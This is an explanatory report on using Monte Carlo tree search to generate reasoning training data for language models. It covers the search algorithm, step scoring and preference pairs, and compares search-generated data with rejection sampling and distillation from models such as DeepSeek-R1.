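# Monte Carlo tree search as a source of reasoning data: why it fell out of favour and the case for revisiting it

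## Reasoning traces and the ways of producing them

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method for choosing a sequence of moves when there are too many sequences to try them all. It builds a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores branches that look good or that it has hardly tried. Its most famous use is in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. From 2023, researchers adapted the method to large language models by treating the worked solution of a maths problem as a sequence of moves. One purpose was to collect good solutions and train models on them. In early 2025, many researchers dropped that idea in favour of two simpler ones, copying solutions from a strong model and rewarding a model directly for right answers. Researchers still disagree about whether search can improve such training data, and much of the newer evidence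 comes from a narrower kind of search that starts from an existing solution.

### What a reasoning trace looks like

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. The reasoning trace is all of that working, including detours and checks. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) formally defines a trace as a sequence of units R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ, separated from the final answer by special markers. Traces tend to be long. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek of its reasoning model on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. The model wrote an average of 8,793 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8% of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without a separate reasoning phase, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

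An invented trace is short enough to examine step by step. Suppose the problem is to find the length of the diagonal of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and an area of 21.

1. The two sides add up to 10. Try whole numbers: 5 and 5 give an area of 25, which is too big.
2. 4 and 6 give 24, still too big.
3. Alternatively, skip the sides. The square of the diagonal is a² + b², which equals (a + b)² − 2ab.
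4. That is 100 − 42 = 58, so the diagonal is √58.
5. Wait, does such a rectangle exist? Sides of 3 and 7 add up to 10 and multiply to 21, and 9 + 49 = 58. Yes.

Each numbered line is a step. A thought is a run of steps that follows one approach until a switch such as "wait" or "alternatively" ends it, so this trace has three thoughts: guessing the sides (steps 1 and 2), using the identity (steps 3 and 4), and checking (step 5). The guessing is a false start, abandoned one guess before the correct pair, 3 and 7.

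Researchers classify the steps in a reasoning trace by what each one does. Under the labelling rules in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), step 3 would be a proposal because "alternatively" introduces a new approach, step 4 a deduction because it only carries out what step 3 set up, and step 5 a verification. No step would count as a "backtrack", because the rules reserve that label for places where the model explicitly recognises an error or a dead end, and here the model simply stops guessing. Step 4 also ends in an answer proposal, which *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as a sentence that reaches an answer and after which the model could plausibly finish. At such points, a model either commits to its answer or goes on to check and revise.

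Where a reasoning step ends is partly a matter of convention. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* treats every sentence as a unit. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Retro-Search*, cut traces at blank lines. Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, have a language model place the boundaries because line breaks can split one step in two or lump several together. The choice affects the shape of the search tree, since a search over steps can branch only where a step ends. Short steps make the tree deep, while long steps make it shallower but allow far more possibilities for each next step.

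### Policies, rollouts and verifiers

Several terms in this field come from reinforcement learning. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible continuation. After step 2 above, a policy might give a 60% chance to some sentence beginning "Alternatively" and a 30% chance to trying 3 and 7. The probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the question and on everything written so far:

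π(trace | question) = π(token₁ | question) × π(token₂ | question, token₁) × …

Sampling means drawing each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can produce a different trace each time. Greedy decoding means always taking the most likely token.

A rollout is a continuation sampled from a given point to a final answer. Rollouts give a crude estimate of an unfinished solution's chance of success. If seven of ten rollouts from the end of step 2 reach the correct answer, √58, the estimate is 0.7. A value model is a second model trained to predict this number without running the rollouts.

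A verifier checks whether the final answer is right. For mathematics, DeepSeek required answers in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare them with the known result. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. This method works when answers are short and checkable, but DeepSeek reported that it works poorly for tasks such as long-form writing, where people can reasonably disagree about what is correct.

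Aichberger and colleagues call a trace accepted if its answer passes the verifier and rejected if it does not. Only the answer is checked, so a trace that reached √58 by a guess, or by two mistakes that cancelled out, would be accepted. In *ReST-MCTS*, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024) based much of their case for tree search on this weakness. Data filtered only by final answer contains many traces with wrong or useless steps, and they argued that this limits how much a model can learn from it.

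There are two ways to use traces and verdicts to improve a model. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce given texts by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that each token of the text becomes more likely given the tokens before it. Training lowers −log π(trace | question), which shrinks as the trace becomes more probable. The texts can come from any source, including a search. If a stronger model wrote them, the procedure is a form of distillation, with the stronger model as teacher and the weaker one as student.

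In reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model generates its own traces instead of learning to copy existing text. A verifier checks the answers, and training makes traces with accepted answers more likely and those with rejected answers less likely.

### Four ways to obtain traces or learn from them

**Tree search.** The policy proposes several candidate next steps, and a search rule picks which to extend, returning to an earlier branch when the current one looks unpromising. Rollouts or a value model provide the signal, which is an estimate of each unfinished solution's chance of ending in a right answer.

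For the rectangle, a tree could have "try 3 and 7" and "skip the sides" as two branches from step 2, and the search would test both before exploring either further. Zhang and colleagues used the correct paths to fine-tune the policy, and the estimates made during the search to train a process reward model, which scores solutions step by step.

In **independent sampling with filtering**, the policy generates every step by itself and starts each attempt again from the question. A verifier checks the final answer once the trace is complete, and that result alone determines whether the trace is kept.

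This is rejection sampling. (In best-of-N, a close relative, a scorer picks the highest-ranked of N attempts.) Its arithmetic is simple. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a single attempt has probability q = 1/2 of producing a usable trace, four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one. If q = 1/100, sixteen attempts give about a 15% chance. Hard problems therefore tend to be missing from the training data, even though the model has most to learn from them.

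In **reinforcement learning**, the policy again chooses every step, and the signal is again whether the final answer is judged correct. But here training uses that signal to update the policy itself, so the next batch of traces comes from a slightly different model.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that "reward" has two meanings here. In search, a reward guides the work on one problem without changing the model's weights, whereas in reinforcement learning it changes the weights and so affects how the model handles other problems. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of traces for the same question, 16 in this case, and scores each one against the group's average. The traces are a valuable by-product of this training. DeepSeek later fine-tuned a set of smaller models on 800,000 samples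 it had generated with DeepSeek-R1.

**Revision of finished traces.** A model takes an existing trace, either its own or another model's, keeps every step up to a chosen point, and writes a new continuation from there. The signal is the verifier's result for the new ending, combined in some versions with a comparison of the new and old endings' lengths.

This family of methods can be called retrospective search. Lu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, start from traces whose answers are already right and look for a shorter way to the same answer. In the rectangle example, they would cut the trace after step 2 and forbid words like "alternatively" in the next step. The model might then write "3 and 7 give 21, so the diagonal is √(9 + 49) = √58", replacing three steps with one. The original trace would then be a small case of underthinking, which means dropping a promising line of reasoning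 too early. Step 5 is arguably a case of the opposite, overthinking, which means continuing after the answer is already clear.

Aichberger and colleagues (November 2026) start instead with rejected traces. They find a step where the model was uncertain, preferably an early one, replace it with a deliberately different step, and keep the new trace if its answer passes.

Researchers mix these methods. DeepSeek's pipeline used reinforcement learning, then rejection sampling and supervised fine-tuning, then more reinforcement learning. *TreeRL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which the training samples come from a tree search instead of from separate attempts. The dispute over search is therefore mostly about whether it is worth using alongside the other methods.

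### Search for answers and search for training data

Tree search can answer questions or generate training data, and good results in one use do not guarantee good results in the other.

When tree search is used only to answer questions, it has to run in full for each one, and it does not improve the model. Two early systems of this kind were Tree of Thoughts and Reasoning via Planning. According to *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023), both relied on prompting a model to judge partial solutions, and their trees went no deeper than 10 and 7 steps.

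When the aim is training data, researchers run the search in advance on questions with known answers. They keep the good traces and fine-tune a model on them, and that model can then answer without tree search. The search therefore adds to training compute, once for each round of data. Known answers also let a verifier check every completed path. A user's question usually comes with no answer key, so a search run on it has to rely on a value model or a vote among its own results.

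Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models*, include this separation in their general design for reasoning models, which has separate pipelines for inference (answering users), training and data generation. The data pipeline works much like the inference pipeline, but it runs independently of users' requests, and its output is used to retrain the models.

Feng and colleagues used search both to improve answers at inference and to produce training data, and connected the two uses in a loop. Search finds better solutions than the policy writes alone, and fine-tuning on those solutions improves the policy. The improved policy then makes the next search better. AlphaZero learned its games through this kind of loop. DeepSeek tried it with a language model and concluded that MCTS can improve the model's answers at inference when a pre-trained value model guides it, but that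 improving the model round after round through its own searches "remains a significant challenge". From here on, this report covers search as a source of data.

### From search to sampling, 2023 to 2025

Feng and colleagues published their AlphaZero-like system in September 2023, and Zhang and colleagues followed with ReST-MCTS* in June 2024. rStar-Math was a late high point. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), it began with 747,000 maths problems and put small models through four rounds of search and retraining. Many outsiders suspected that OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model released in September 2024, relied on something similar, and in January 2025 Besta and colleagues still listed MCTS among the likely ingredients of such models. That same month, DeepSeek listed MCTS among its unsuccessful attempts in its report on R1, a model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement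 learning on checked answers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI also presented Kimi k1.5 that month, which reached competitive results through reinforcement learning with no tree search, value model or process reward model. In April 2025 Lu and colleagues published Retro-Search, hoping to revive interest in search as a source of synthetic reasoning data, a direction they said had "recently fallen out of favor".

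## How Monte Carlo tree search generates training data, and what it achieved by early 2025

To generate training data, Monte Carlo tree search starts from a question with a known answer. The question is the root of a tree. Each node below it holds one step, so the path from the root to a node is a partial solution. For every node, the program records how many times the search has passed through it and the average reward from those visits.

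### One pass of the search

*Enhancing Reasoning through Process Supervision with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a plain version of the algorithm, which repeats four stages. Suppose the problem is again to find the diagonal of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 21.

1. Selection. The program starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing one child at each node, until it reaches a node that can still take more children. Here it might stop at "the two sides add up to 10".
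2. Expansion. The policy samples a next step from that point, such as "so b = 10 − a", and the program adds it to the tree as a new node. The sampling is random enough that repeated visits produce different steps.
3. Rollout. The policy carries on from the new step until it reaches a final answer.
4. Backpropagation. The verifier compares that answer with √58. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the program adds this reward and one visit to every node on the path back to the root. (The procedure of the same name that trains neural networks is unrelated. No weights change during a search.)

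In the standard algorithm, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, rollouts consist of random moves. Random words would not finish a calculation the way random moves finish a board game, so here the policy has to write the rollout. After enough passes, Li and colleagues choose the most promising next step, start a new search from there, and repeat until the solution is complete.

### Choosing a branch: UCT and PUCT

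To balance promising branches against neglected ones, the selection stage usually follows a rule called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds for trees". It gives each child the score

mean reward + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of visits to the child, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant that the researchers set. The second term is large for a child with few visits and shrinks as the visits add up. A child with no visits has an infinite score, so the search tries every child at least once.

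Suppose the search has made seven visits to the root of the rectangle problem and has three possible first steps.

| First step | Visits | Mean reward | Score with c = 1.4 | Score with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: use a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab | 4 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 1.10 |
| B: guess whole-number sides | 2 | 0.50 | 1.88 | 0.99 |
| C: put b = 21/a and solve for a | 1 | 0 | 1.95 | 0.70 |

With c = 1.4 the rule picks C, and with c = 0.5 it picks A. C is a sound approach, and its one rollout may well have failed because of an algebra mistake. The larger constant makes the search try C again. If that rollout also fails, C's score drops to 1.43 and the next visit goes to B. The smaller constant keeps the search on A and could leave C without another visit for a long time. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets c to 2 to encourage exploration.

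UCT ignores what the policy thinks of each step. A variant called PUCT brings that in:

mean reward + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the policy's probability for the step. If the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then with c = 1.4 the scores are 1.19, 0.87 and 0.19, and the search goes to A. With the same constant, UCT chose C. PUCT saves rollouts when the policy gives good steps high probability, but it spends very few on an unusual step, which may be the one a hard problem needs.

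Unlike a move in a game, a step of text also needs its probability p adjusted for length. Token probabilities multiply, so a long step looks unlikely even when every word in it is predictable. For example, thirty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.04. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (Chen, Liao and colleagues) therefore averages over the tokens by taking the exponential of their mean log-probability, which gives 0.9 for the same step. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) also uses PUCT and adjusts p for the length of the step.

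### Why researchers expected search to win

Search is appealing because independent sampling can take many attempts to find a solution that needs several insights. If a solution needs five insights and the policy finds each one with probability 0.3, a complete attempt contains all five with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or about once in 412 attempts.

Now suppose a perfect check follows each insight. The policy retries the first insight until it passes, which takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, tries on average, and then moves on to the second. All five take about 17 step attempts. Without the check, the 412 full attempts contain five steps each, or roughly 2,060 step attempts. The gap grows quickly with the length of the solution. Ten insights take about 33 step attempts with the check and about 169,000 full attempts without it.

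All of this depends on having a reliable way to check partial work. If the check passes every right step but also half of the wrong ones, about 98% of the finished solutions contain an error, and the expected number of step attempts rises from 17 to about 370. That is still better than blind sampling, but most of the advantage is gone.

Nobody had a perfect check for ordinary mathematical text, so each research group used a substitute:

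- Li and colleagues relied on rollouts alone. A step is good if solutions that pass through it tend to end in the right answer.
- Chen and colleagues trained a value model and skipped the rollouts, which they considered too slow. They used the true reward only when a branch reached a final answer.
- Zhang and colleagues combined a value model with a short look ahead. From the most promising new step, the policy wrote up to two further steps, and the program averaged the value model's first estimate with the best value it saw on the way.
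- Xie and colleagues added the verifier's result to the model's own probability that its partial solution was correct.
- Guan and colleagues had the policy write Python code alongside each step and discarded any step whose code failed to run. Code that runs can still compute the wrong thing, so they also scored steps by how often they led to right answers.

Guan and colleagues argued that the main alternative at the time, copying solutions from GPT-4, was limited because problems GPT-4 could not solve never entered the training set, and that larger datasets were helping less and less. They cited OpenMathInstruct-2, where eight times as much data added only 3.9% on MATH, a widely used set of school competition problems. They hoped search would let a small model find solutions that it could not write in one go, and would label every step without paying anyone.

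AlphaZero's success also encouraged researchers to use MCTS. Xie and colleagues modelled their training loop on AlphaZero and described MCTS as a "policy improvement operator", a procedure that turns a policy into a better one.

### What a finished tree provides

Most obviously, a tree provides whole traces for supervised fine-tuning. Guan and colleagues selected traces more strictly than Zhang and colleagues, keeping only the two correct paths per problem whose steps had the highest average value.

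A tree also provides pairs of preferred and rejected steps. Two children of the same node share everything that came before, so any difference in their results should come from the step itself. Xie and colleagues paired the highest-value child with the lowest-value one at each depth, then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text and needs no separate reward model.

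In the rectangle example, the pair would be A over C, which slightly underrates C. Xie and colleagues allowed for such errors by using the visit counts. With four visits to A and one to C, their formula gives a weight of 0.8 to "A is better" and 0.2 to the opposite. Guan and colleagues used pairs to train a scorer, which they called a process preference model, rather than to train the policy. They had found the tree's values too noisy to serve as exact targets but good enough to separate the best steps from the worst.

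Numerical step scores keep more of the information. Li and colleagues compare each step's mean reward with the mean over all its siblings and multiply the difference by the number of visits:

score = n × (mean reward of the step − mean reward of all siblings)

They also multiply by a constant that sets the scale. In the example, four of the seven visits led to right answers, a mean of 0.57. A therefore scores 4 × (0.75 − 0.57) = 0.71, B scores −0.14 and C scores −0.57. These scores weight the log-probability of each step in training, which makes A more likely and C less likely, and barely changes B. Li and colleagues compared this method with training on best-and-worst pairs, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. After four rounds, the model trained on scores solved 51.9% of MATH and the one trained on pairs solved 48.5%.

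Zhang and colleagues also made the score reflect progress. In a correct three-step solution, the score rises from 1/3 to 2/3 to 1. If the third step contains a calculation error, the score instead falls from 2/3 to 1/2, because the step is wrong and the solution still needs one more correct step. They trained their value model to predict these scores for any partial solution.

The traces and scores then retrain both the policy and the value model for the next round of search. Chen and colleagues did the retraining in one go, with a single network that has one output layer for the next token and another for the value. It minimises

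−log π(correct trace | question) + β × Σ (predicted value − value from the tree)²

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on correct traces. The sum runs over the steps of both correct and incorrect traces, because a value model must also detect when a solution is going wrong. β balances the two terms.

Xie and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for running the search again after each update. Preference training lowers the probability only of bad answers that appear in the data. If the data come from an old policy that never produced a certain bad answer, the current policy can keep giving that answer a high probability however long training lasts. In practice the benefit depended on the task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 76.4% with fresh searches and 70.8% with searches that used the initial policy. On MATH the figures were 32.2% and 31.9%.

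### Results against other training data

Most of these papers report their highest scores with search also running at test time. The table instead shows the percentage of MATH problems each model solved without tree search, after training either on data from search or on the alternative the researchers compared it with. The models and test sets differ, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

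| Work | Starting model | Search data | Alternative | What the alternative was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (AlphaMath) | DeepSeekMath-Base-7B | 53.6 | 57.4 | 776,000 solutions from GPT-4 and people |
| Zhang and colleagues (ReST-MCTS*) | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 34.3 | 33.5 | The model's own samples, filtered by final answer |
| Xie and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 32.2 | 32.9 | Preferences between whole solutions |
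| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.9 | 48.0 | Rejection sampling |
| Guan and colleagues (rStar-Math) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 78.4 | 73.4 | Two correct solutions out of 32 samples |

AlphaMath showed that a model could improve at mathematics without solutions written by humans or GPT-4. Chen and colleagues used only 15,000 questions with their final answers, taken from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. In each of three rounds, they built ten trees per question and sampled up to four correct and four incorrect traces, which gave them 57,000 to 59,000 correct traces per round. The model's score on MATH rose from 33.2% to 53.6%.

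That put it ahead of most models of its size that had learned from such solutions, but behind DeepSeek's own fine-tuned version, the alternative in the table. It overtook DeepSeek's version only when the value model also guided its answers at test time, which raised its score to 66.3%.

It is harder to tell how much of this gain came from the tree search, because the main comparison doesn't include the same model trained on filtered samples, which would have taken less compute. The gain also depended heavily on the starting model. Two rounds of AlphaMath raised the MATH score of a model already trained on 27,000 annotated solutions from 56.1% to 58.8%. Some of the 20-point gain over the untuned model therefore probably came from fine-tuning on correct solutions, which would have helped however those solutions were produced.

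Zhang and colleagues compared ReST-MCTS*, their tree search method, with ReST-EM, a form of rejection sampling that takes less compute, and with Self-Rewarding, in which the model judges its own work. They trained three models for two rounds each. After the second round, tree search led ReST-EM by 2.2 to 2.6 points on all three models, averaged over MATH and two harder science and exam benchmarks.

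The detailed results are less impressive. On MATH, the lead was under one point for two of the models, and the third, SciGLM-6B, did better with ReST-EM (25.9% against 23.9%). Mistral-7B rose from 29.3% to 31.1% on MATH in the first round, then fell to 24.4% in the second. LLaMA-3 finished with an average of 29.0%, practically the same as its score before any training when the prompt included a few worked examples. The second round raised all three averages, but the improvement was much less steady than AlphaZero's.

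Xie and colleagues ran the fairest test of the step-level idea. They took a Mistral-7B model that they had already fine-tuned on about 540,000 maths and coding problems, and ran the search on 24,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH. The trees were small, with five search passes at each step, five candidates for the first step and three for later ones, and a depth of at most four. Each question took about two minutes, so one pass through the data took around 30 days on a single A100 GPU, although about 30% of the data was usually enough.

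A comparison version with a similar compute budget sampled whole solutions and formed preferences between them. Search scored higher on GSM8K, 80.7% to 79.7%, but 0.7 points lower on MATH.

Search pulled ahead on MATH when Xie and colleagues gave it reference solutions, reaching 34.7%. The solutions raised the accuracy of the training signals from 81.2% to 97.9%, which is consistent with the five-insight arithmetic, where search helps more when the check is better. Relying on reference solutions also weakens the case for search, since a researcher who already has them has less need of a tree to find them. Their comparison table doesn't include a whole-solution version given the same reference solutions. Search did better outside mathematics. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, it reached 74.8% against 63.1% for whole solutions, although training the model to answer directly,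 without reasoning, gave 79.3%.

Li and colleagues report a cleaner result, in which training on search data beat rejection sampling by almost four points for Llama and two and a half for a DeepSeek model. However, the Llama score used four rounds of search data, and the rejection sampling baseline is a single result. After one round, the lead was about two points. The gains also stopped early, once the model had trained on about 2,000 problems from each dataset.

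### rStar-Math, the largest attempt

rStar-Math applied the same recipe on a much larger scale, to 747,000 problems. A 7-billion-parameter model was too weak to start the process, so in the first round Guan and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia searched with the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, using eight rollouts per problem. They fine-tuned the small model on the results and used it for the searches from the second round on, with 16 rollouts per problem. From the third round, the process preference model guided the search. In the fourth, they gave problems that were still unsolved 64 more rollouts and, if necessary, 128.

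The first round took about two weeks on 80 H100 GPUs. The second and third took three days each on 60 smaller A100s, and the fourth took a week. In total, generating the data took roughly 1,900 GPU-days.

The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% to 90% over the four rounds, and the share for Olympiad-level problems rose from 21% to 81%. Guan and colleagues then checked 20 of the remaining unsolved problems and found that 19 had wrong answers in the dataset, so they ran no further rounds.

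The policy's score on MATH without search rose every round, from 69.6% to 73.6%, 75.8% and finally 78.4%. By the third round, the small model had surpassed its first teacher, the large model that started the process, which scored 75.3%. This is the best evidence from the period that the AlphaZero loop can work for language models, at least for a few rounds and on problems with checkable answers.

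Guan and colleagues also compared search with independent sampling as a source of training data. Using the same policy as in the final search, they sampled 32 solutions per problem, ranked them with a reward model that judges whole solutions, and kept two correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on these solutions scored 73.4% on MATH, five points less than when trained on the search data. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it scored 13.3% with the sampled data and 26.7% with the search data.

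The advantage looks real, but its size is uncertain. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so doubling the score meant solving eight instead of four. On AMC 2023, another competition, the two models tied at 47.5%, and on GSM8K they were 0.4 points apart. The final search also spent far more effort on hard problems than 32 samples could, so its training set probably contained more of them, and we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from better steps and how much from harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the Qwen team's own fine-tuned version, scored 82.6% on MATH in a single pass, compared with 78.4% for the search-trained policy, though it did much worse on AIME.

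rStar-Math achieved its headline scores by adding search at test time. With 64 search trajectories per problem and the preference model choosing among them, it reached 90.0% on MATH and 53.3% on AIME, which was remarkable for a 7-billion-parameter model. Guan and colleagues compared these scores mainly with those of OpenAI's o1-preview (85.5% and 44.6%) and o1-mini (90.0% and 56.7%).

In the rStar-Math paper's own results, two larger models were already level with it on MATH (Alibaba's QwQ-32B-preview at 90.6% and DeepSeek-V3 at 90.2%), although rStar-Math was still ahead of both on AIME. Later the same month, DeepSeek reported 79.8% on AIME 2024 for R1, which answers by writing one long trace. R1 is a far larger model, so its score cannot show that search data are worse for a model of a given size, but it did show that the highest scores no longer required tree search.

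By the summer of 2025, the leading labs had moved on to harder tests. *Population-Evolve* (2025) cites OpenAI's announcement that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Former medallists gave its work 35 out of 42 points, a gold-medal score.

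## Sampling and filtering traces from a strong model

The main rival to tree search as a source of training data is much simpler. Researchers ask a strong model for complete solutions, keep the good ones and train a smaller model on them. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose questions with known answers, preferably hard ones.
2. Sample N complete traces per question from the teacher, with enough randomness that they differ.
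3. Compare each final answer with the known one and drop the traces that got it wrong.
4. Drop damaged text. Min, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve*, used simple rules to remove gibberish, repetition and traces that mixed English with Chinese.
5. Fine-tune the student on the pairs of question and trace that remain.

This is distillation with a rejection step. If the model samples from itself instead of a teacher, the same five steps are ordinary rejection sampling.

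### How many samples a hard question needs

Suppose the teacher solves a question in 5% of its attempts. The chance of at least one correct trace is 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56% with 16 samples and 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ = 96% with 64. Independent sampling can therefore produce correct traces for fairly hard questions, but it also produces many failed attempts, which tend to be long. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) measured the traces of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024. Correct traces averaged 8,059 tokens and incorrect ones 14,696. A 5% success rate means 19 wrong attempts for every right one on average, so at those lengths each usable trace takes about 287,000 tokens to generate.

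Now suppose a stronger teacher solves the same question 40% of the time. Four samples give an 87% chance of at least one correct trace, and each usable trace takes about 30,000 tokens. Tree search is meant to get more correct traces from a given policy. Using a stronger policy achieves much of the same gain without a value model or rollouts from half-finished solutions. It doesn't help with questions that are also too hard for the teacher. If the teacher solves a question one time in a thousand, 64 samples give only a 6% chance of a correct trace.

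The filter also changes the mix of questions. Suppose the teacher solves 500 easy questions half the time and 500 hard ones 5% of the time, with 16 samples each. Keeping every correct trace gives about 4,000 easy traces and 400 hard ones, so hard questions make up 9% of the data. Keeping only one trace per question raises that to 36%, and also drawing 64 samples for each hard question raises it to 49%. The mix seems to matter. When Min and colleagues left the hard maths problems out of their training data, the average score over three tests fell from 62.0% to 56.8%.

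Filtering by final answer also keeps traces that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, a problem that is worst for multiple-choice questions. If a teacher can solve 5% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it gets about 29% right, and about five-sixths of the accepted traces are lucky guesses. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) describes an early test of how much this hurts, on questions about dates. Students trained on traces that people had checked for sound reasoning did 5–8% better than students trained on the same number of traces selected only for right answers. But the stricter check left fewer traces to train on.

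### Two projects that moved away from trees

In late 2024, two academic projects trying to reproduce OpenAI's o1 started with tree search and then dropped it. Their reports probably did as much as any benchmark to make the move away from it look sensible.

The first was *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), by Yiwei Qin and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter maths model to write one numbered step at a time and grew a tree from each question. With three options per step and ten levels, the last level alone would have needed 3¹⁰ = 59,049 steps, so they had o1-mini judge every step and kept only a few that it marked correct. To turn a tree into a long trace, they followed a wrong branch, explained the error and returned to the right branch. For the rectangle, that could mean trying whole-number sides, giving up and going back to the identity. Models trained on the raw traces did poorly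 until GPT-4o rewrote the text to read more smoothly.

The result was only 327 long traces. For comparison, Qin and colleagues also took direct solutions, without wrong turns, from the same trees. Training on the long traces gave 47.0% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, against 38.6% for the direct solutions. With a second starting model, the scores were 42.8% and 34.8%. This is good evidence for including false starts and corrections in training data. It is weaker evidence for using trees, because both datasets came from trees and OpenAI's models did much of the work as judge and editor.

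The second part of the project, by Huang and colleagues, appeared a month later and used those models directly. o1-mini shows users only a summary of its reasoning. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, Huang and colleagues prompted o1-mini to expand its summaries into long traces and fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The fine-tuned model beat o1-preview on AIME. The survey notes that this doesn't put it ahead of o1-mini, which also beats o1-preview on AIME. Huang and colleagues seem to have had mixed feelings about the result, since they subtitled their paper "Big Progress or Bitter Lesson?"

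The other project, STILL (short for "slow thinking with LLMs"), came from Renmin University of China. Its first report, *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2024), combined a policy and a reward model, both built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with an MCTS-like search at test time. On 500 MATH problems, the search reached 70.8%, compared with 69.0% for best-of-100 with the same reward model. The gap was wider on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems (34.3% against 30.3%).

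A smaller experiment in the same report, which involved no search, looks more important in hindsight. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 10,000 worked solutions and varied only the model that had written them. Fine-tuning on the policy's own solutions lowered its score on MATH slightly, from 48.2% to 46.5%, while fine-tuning on solutions from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model raised it to 54.8%.

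A month later the team gave up on the search framework, and Min and colleagues list three reasons. The reward model, trained on maths, worked badly in other subjects. Tree search was too slow for answering users. They had also not managed to use the extra computation to train a better model. The first and third reasons also bear on using search to generate training data, but the second does not, because it concerns speed at test time.

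They could also now copy traces from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had just released reasoning models whose full traces were visible. Min and colleagues named human writers, MCTS and distillation as three ways to obtain long traces, and chose distillation because it was simple and suited their budget. They did not test it against MCTS. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on traces from both companies' models. GPQA in the table is a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions.

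| Training data | MATH | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 13.3 | 43.4 |
| 1,100 distilled traces | 86.0 | 33.3 | 48.0 |
| 1,100 distilled and 1,800 self-generated traces | 89.8 | 40.0 | 56.1 |
| 3,900 distilled traces | 90.2 | 46.7 | 55.1 |

Training on a few thousand traces raised the AIME score from 4 problems out of 30 to 14. The third row shows that, after a short course of distillation, the model's own correct answers were nearly as useful as more of the teachers' traces. (Several versions of the model contributed to the pool of self-generated traces, so some may owe their quality to versions trained on more distilled data.) Min and colleagues made at most 20 attempts per problem, and they suspected that this limit explained why the gains faded after the first rounds. That is plausible, because at a 1% success rate, 20 attempts give only an 18% chance of at least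 one correct trace.

The team's third report, in March 2025, was mainly about reinforcement learning, but it also compared distilled traces with synthetic ones. Chen, Min and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 synthetic traces constructed to contain checking and reflection, and its MATH score fell from 47.0% to 19.7%. When they used 50,000 traces distilled from DeepSeek-R1 instead, the score rose to 82.9%. The distilled set was ten times larger, so the comparison was uneven, but size cannot explain why the synthetic traces made the model worse. Those traces seem to have taught the model to imitate the form of long reasoning without much of the substance.

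### DeepSeek's comparison, and one with rStar-Math

*DeepSeek-R1* reports the comparison that researchers cite most often, between two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek fine-tuned one on R1's traces and trained the other with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. On AIME 2024, the distilled copy scored 72.6% and the other 47.0%.

Results from Chen, Min and colleagues at Renmin agree. They measured DeepSeek's distilled model at 70.4%, while their own reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-32B from 2.1% to 37.1%, with the score still rising at the end of the run. Distillation was the easy choice for anyone with a fixed budget and access to R1's traces. But the comparison leaves out the cost of making R1, and the distilled model benefits from reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already done on a much larger model.

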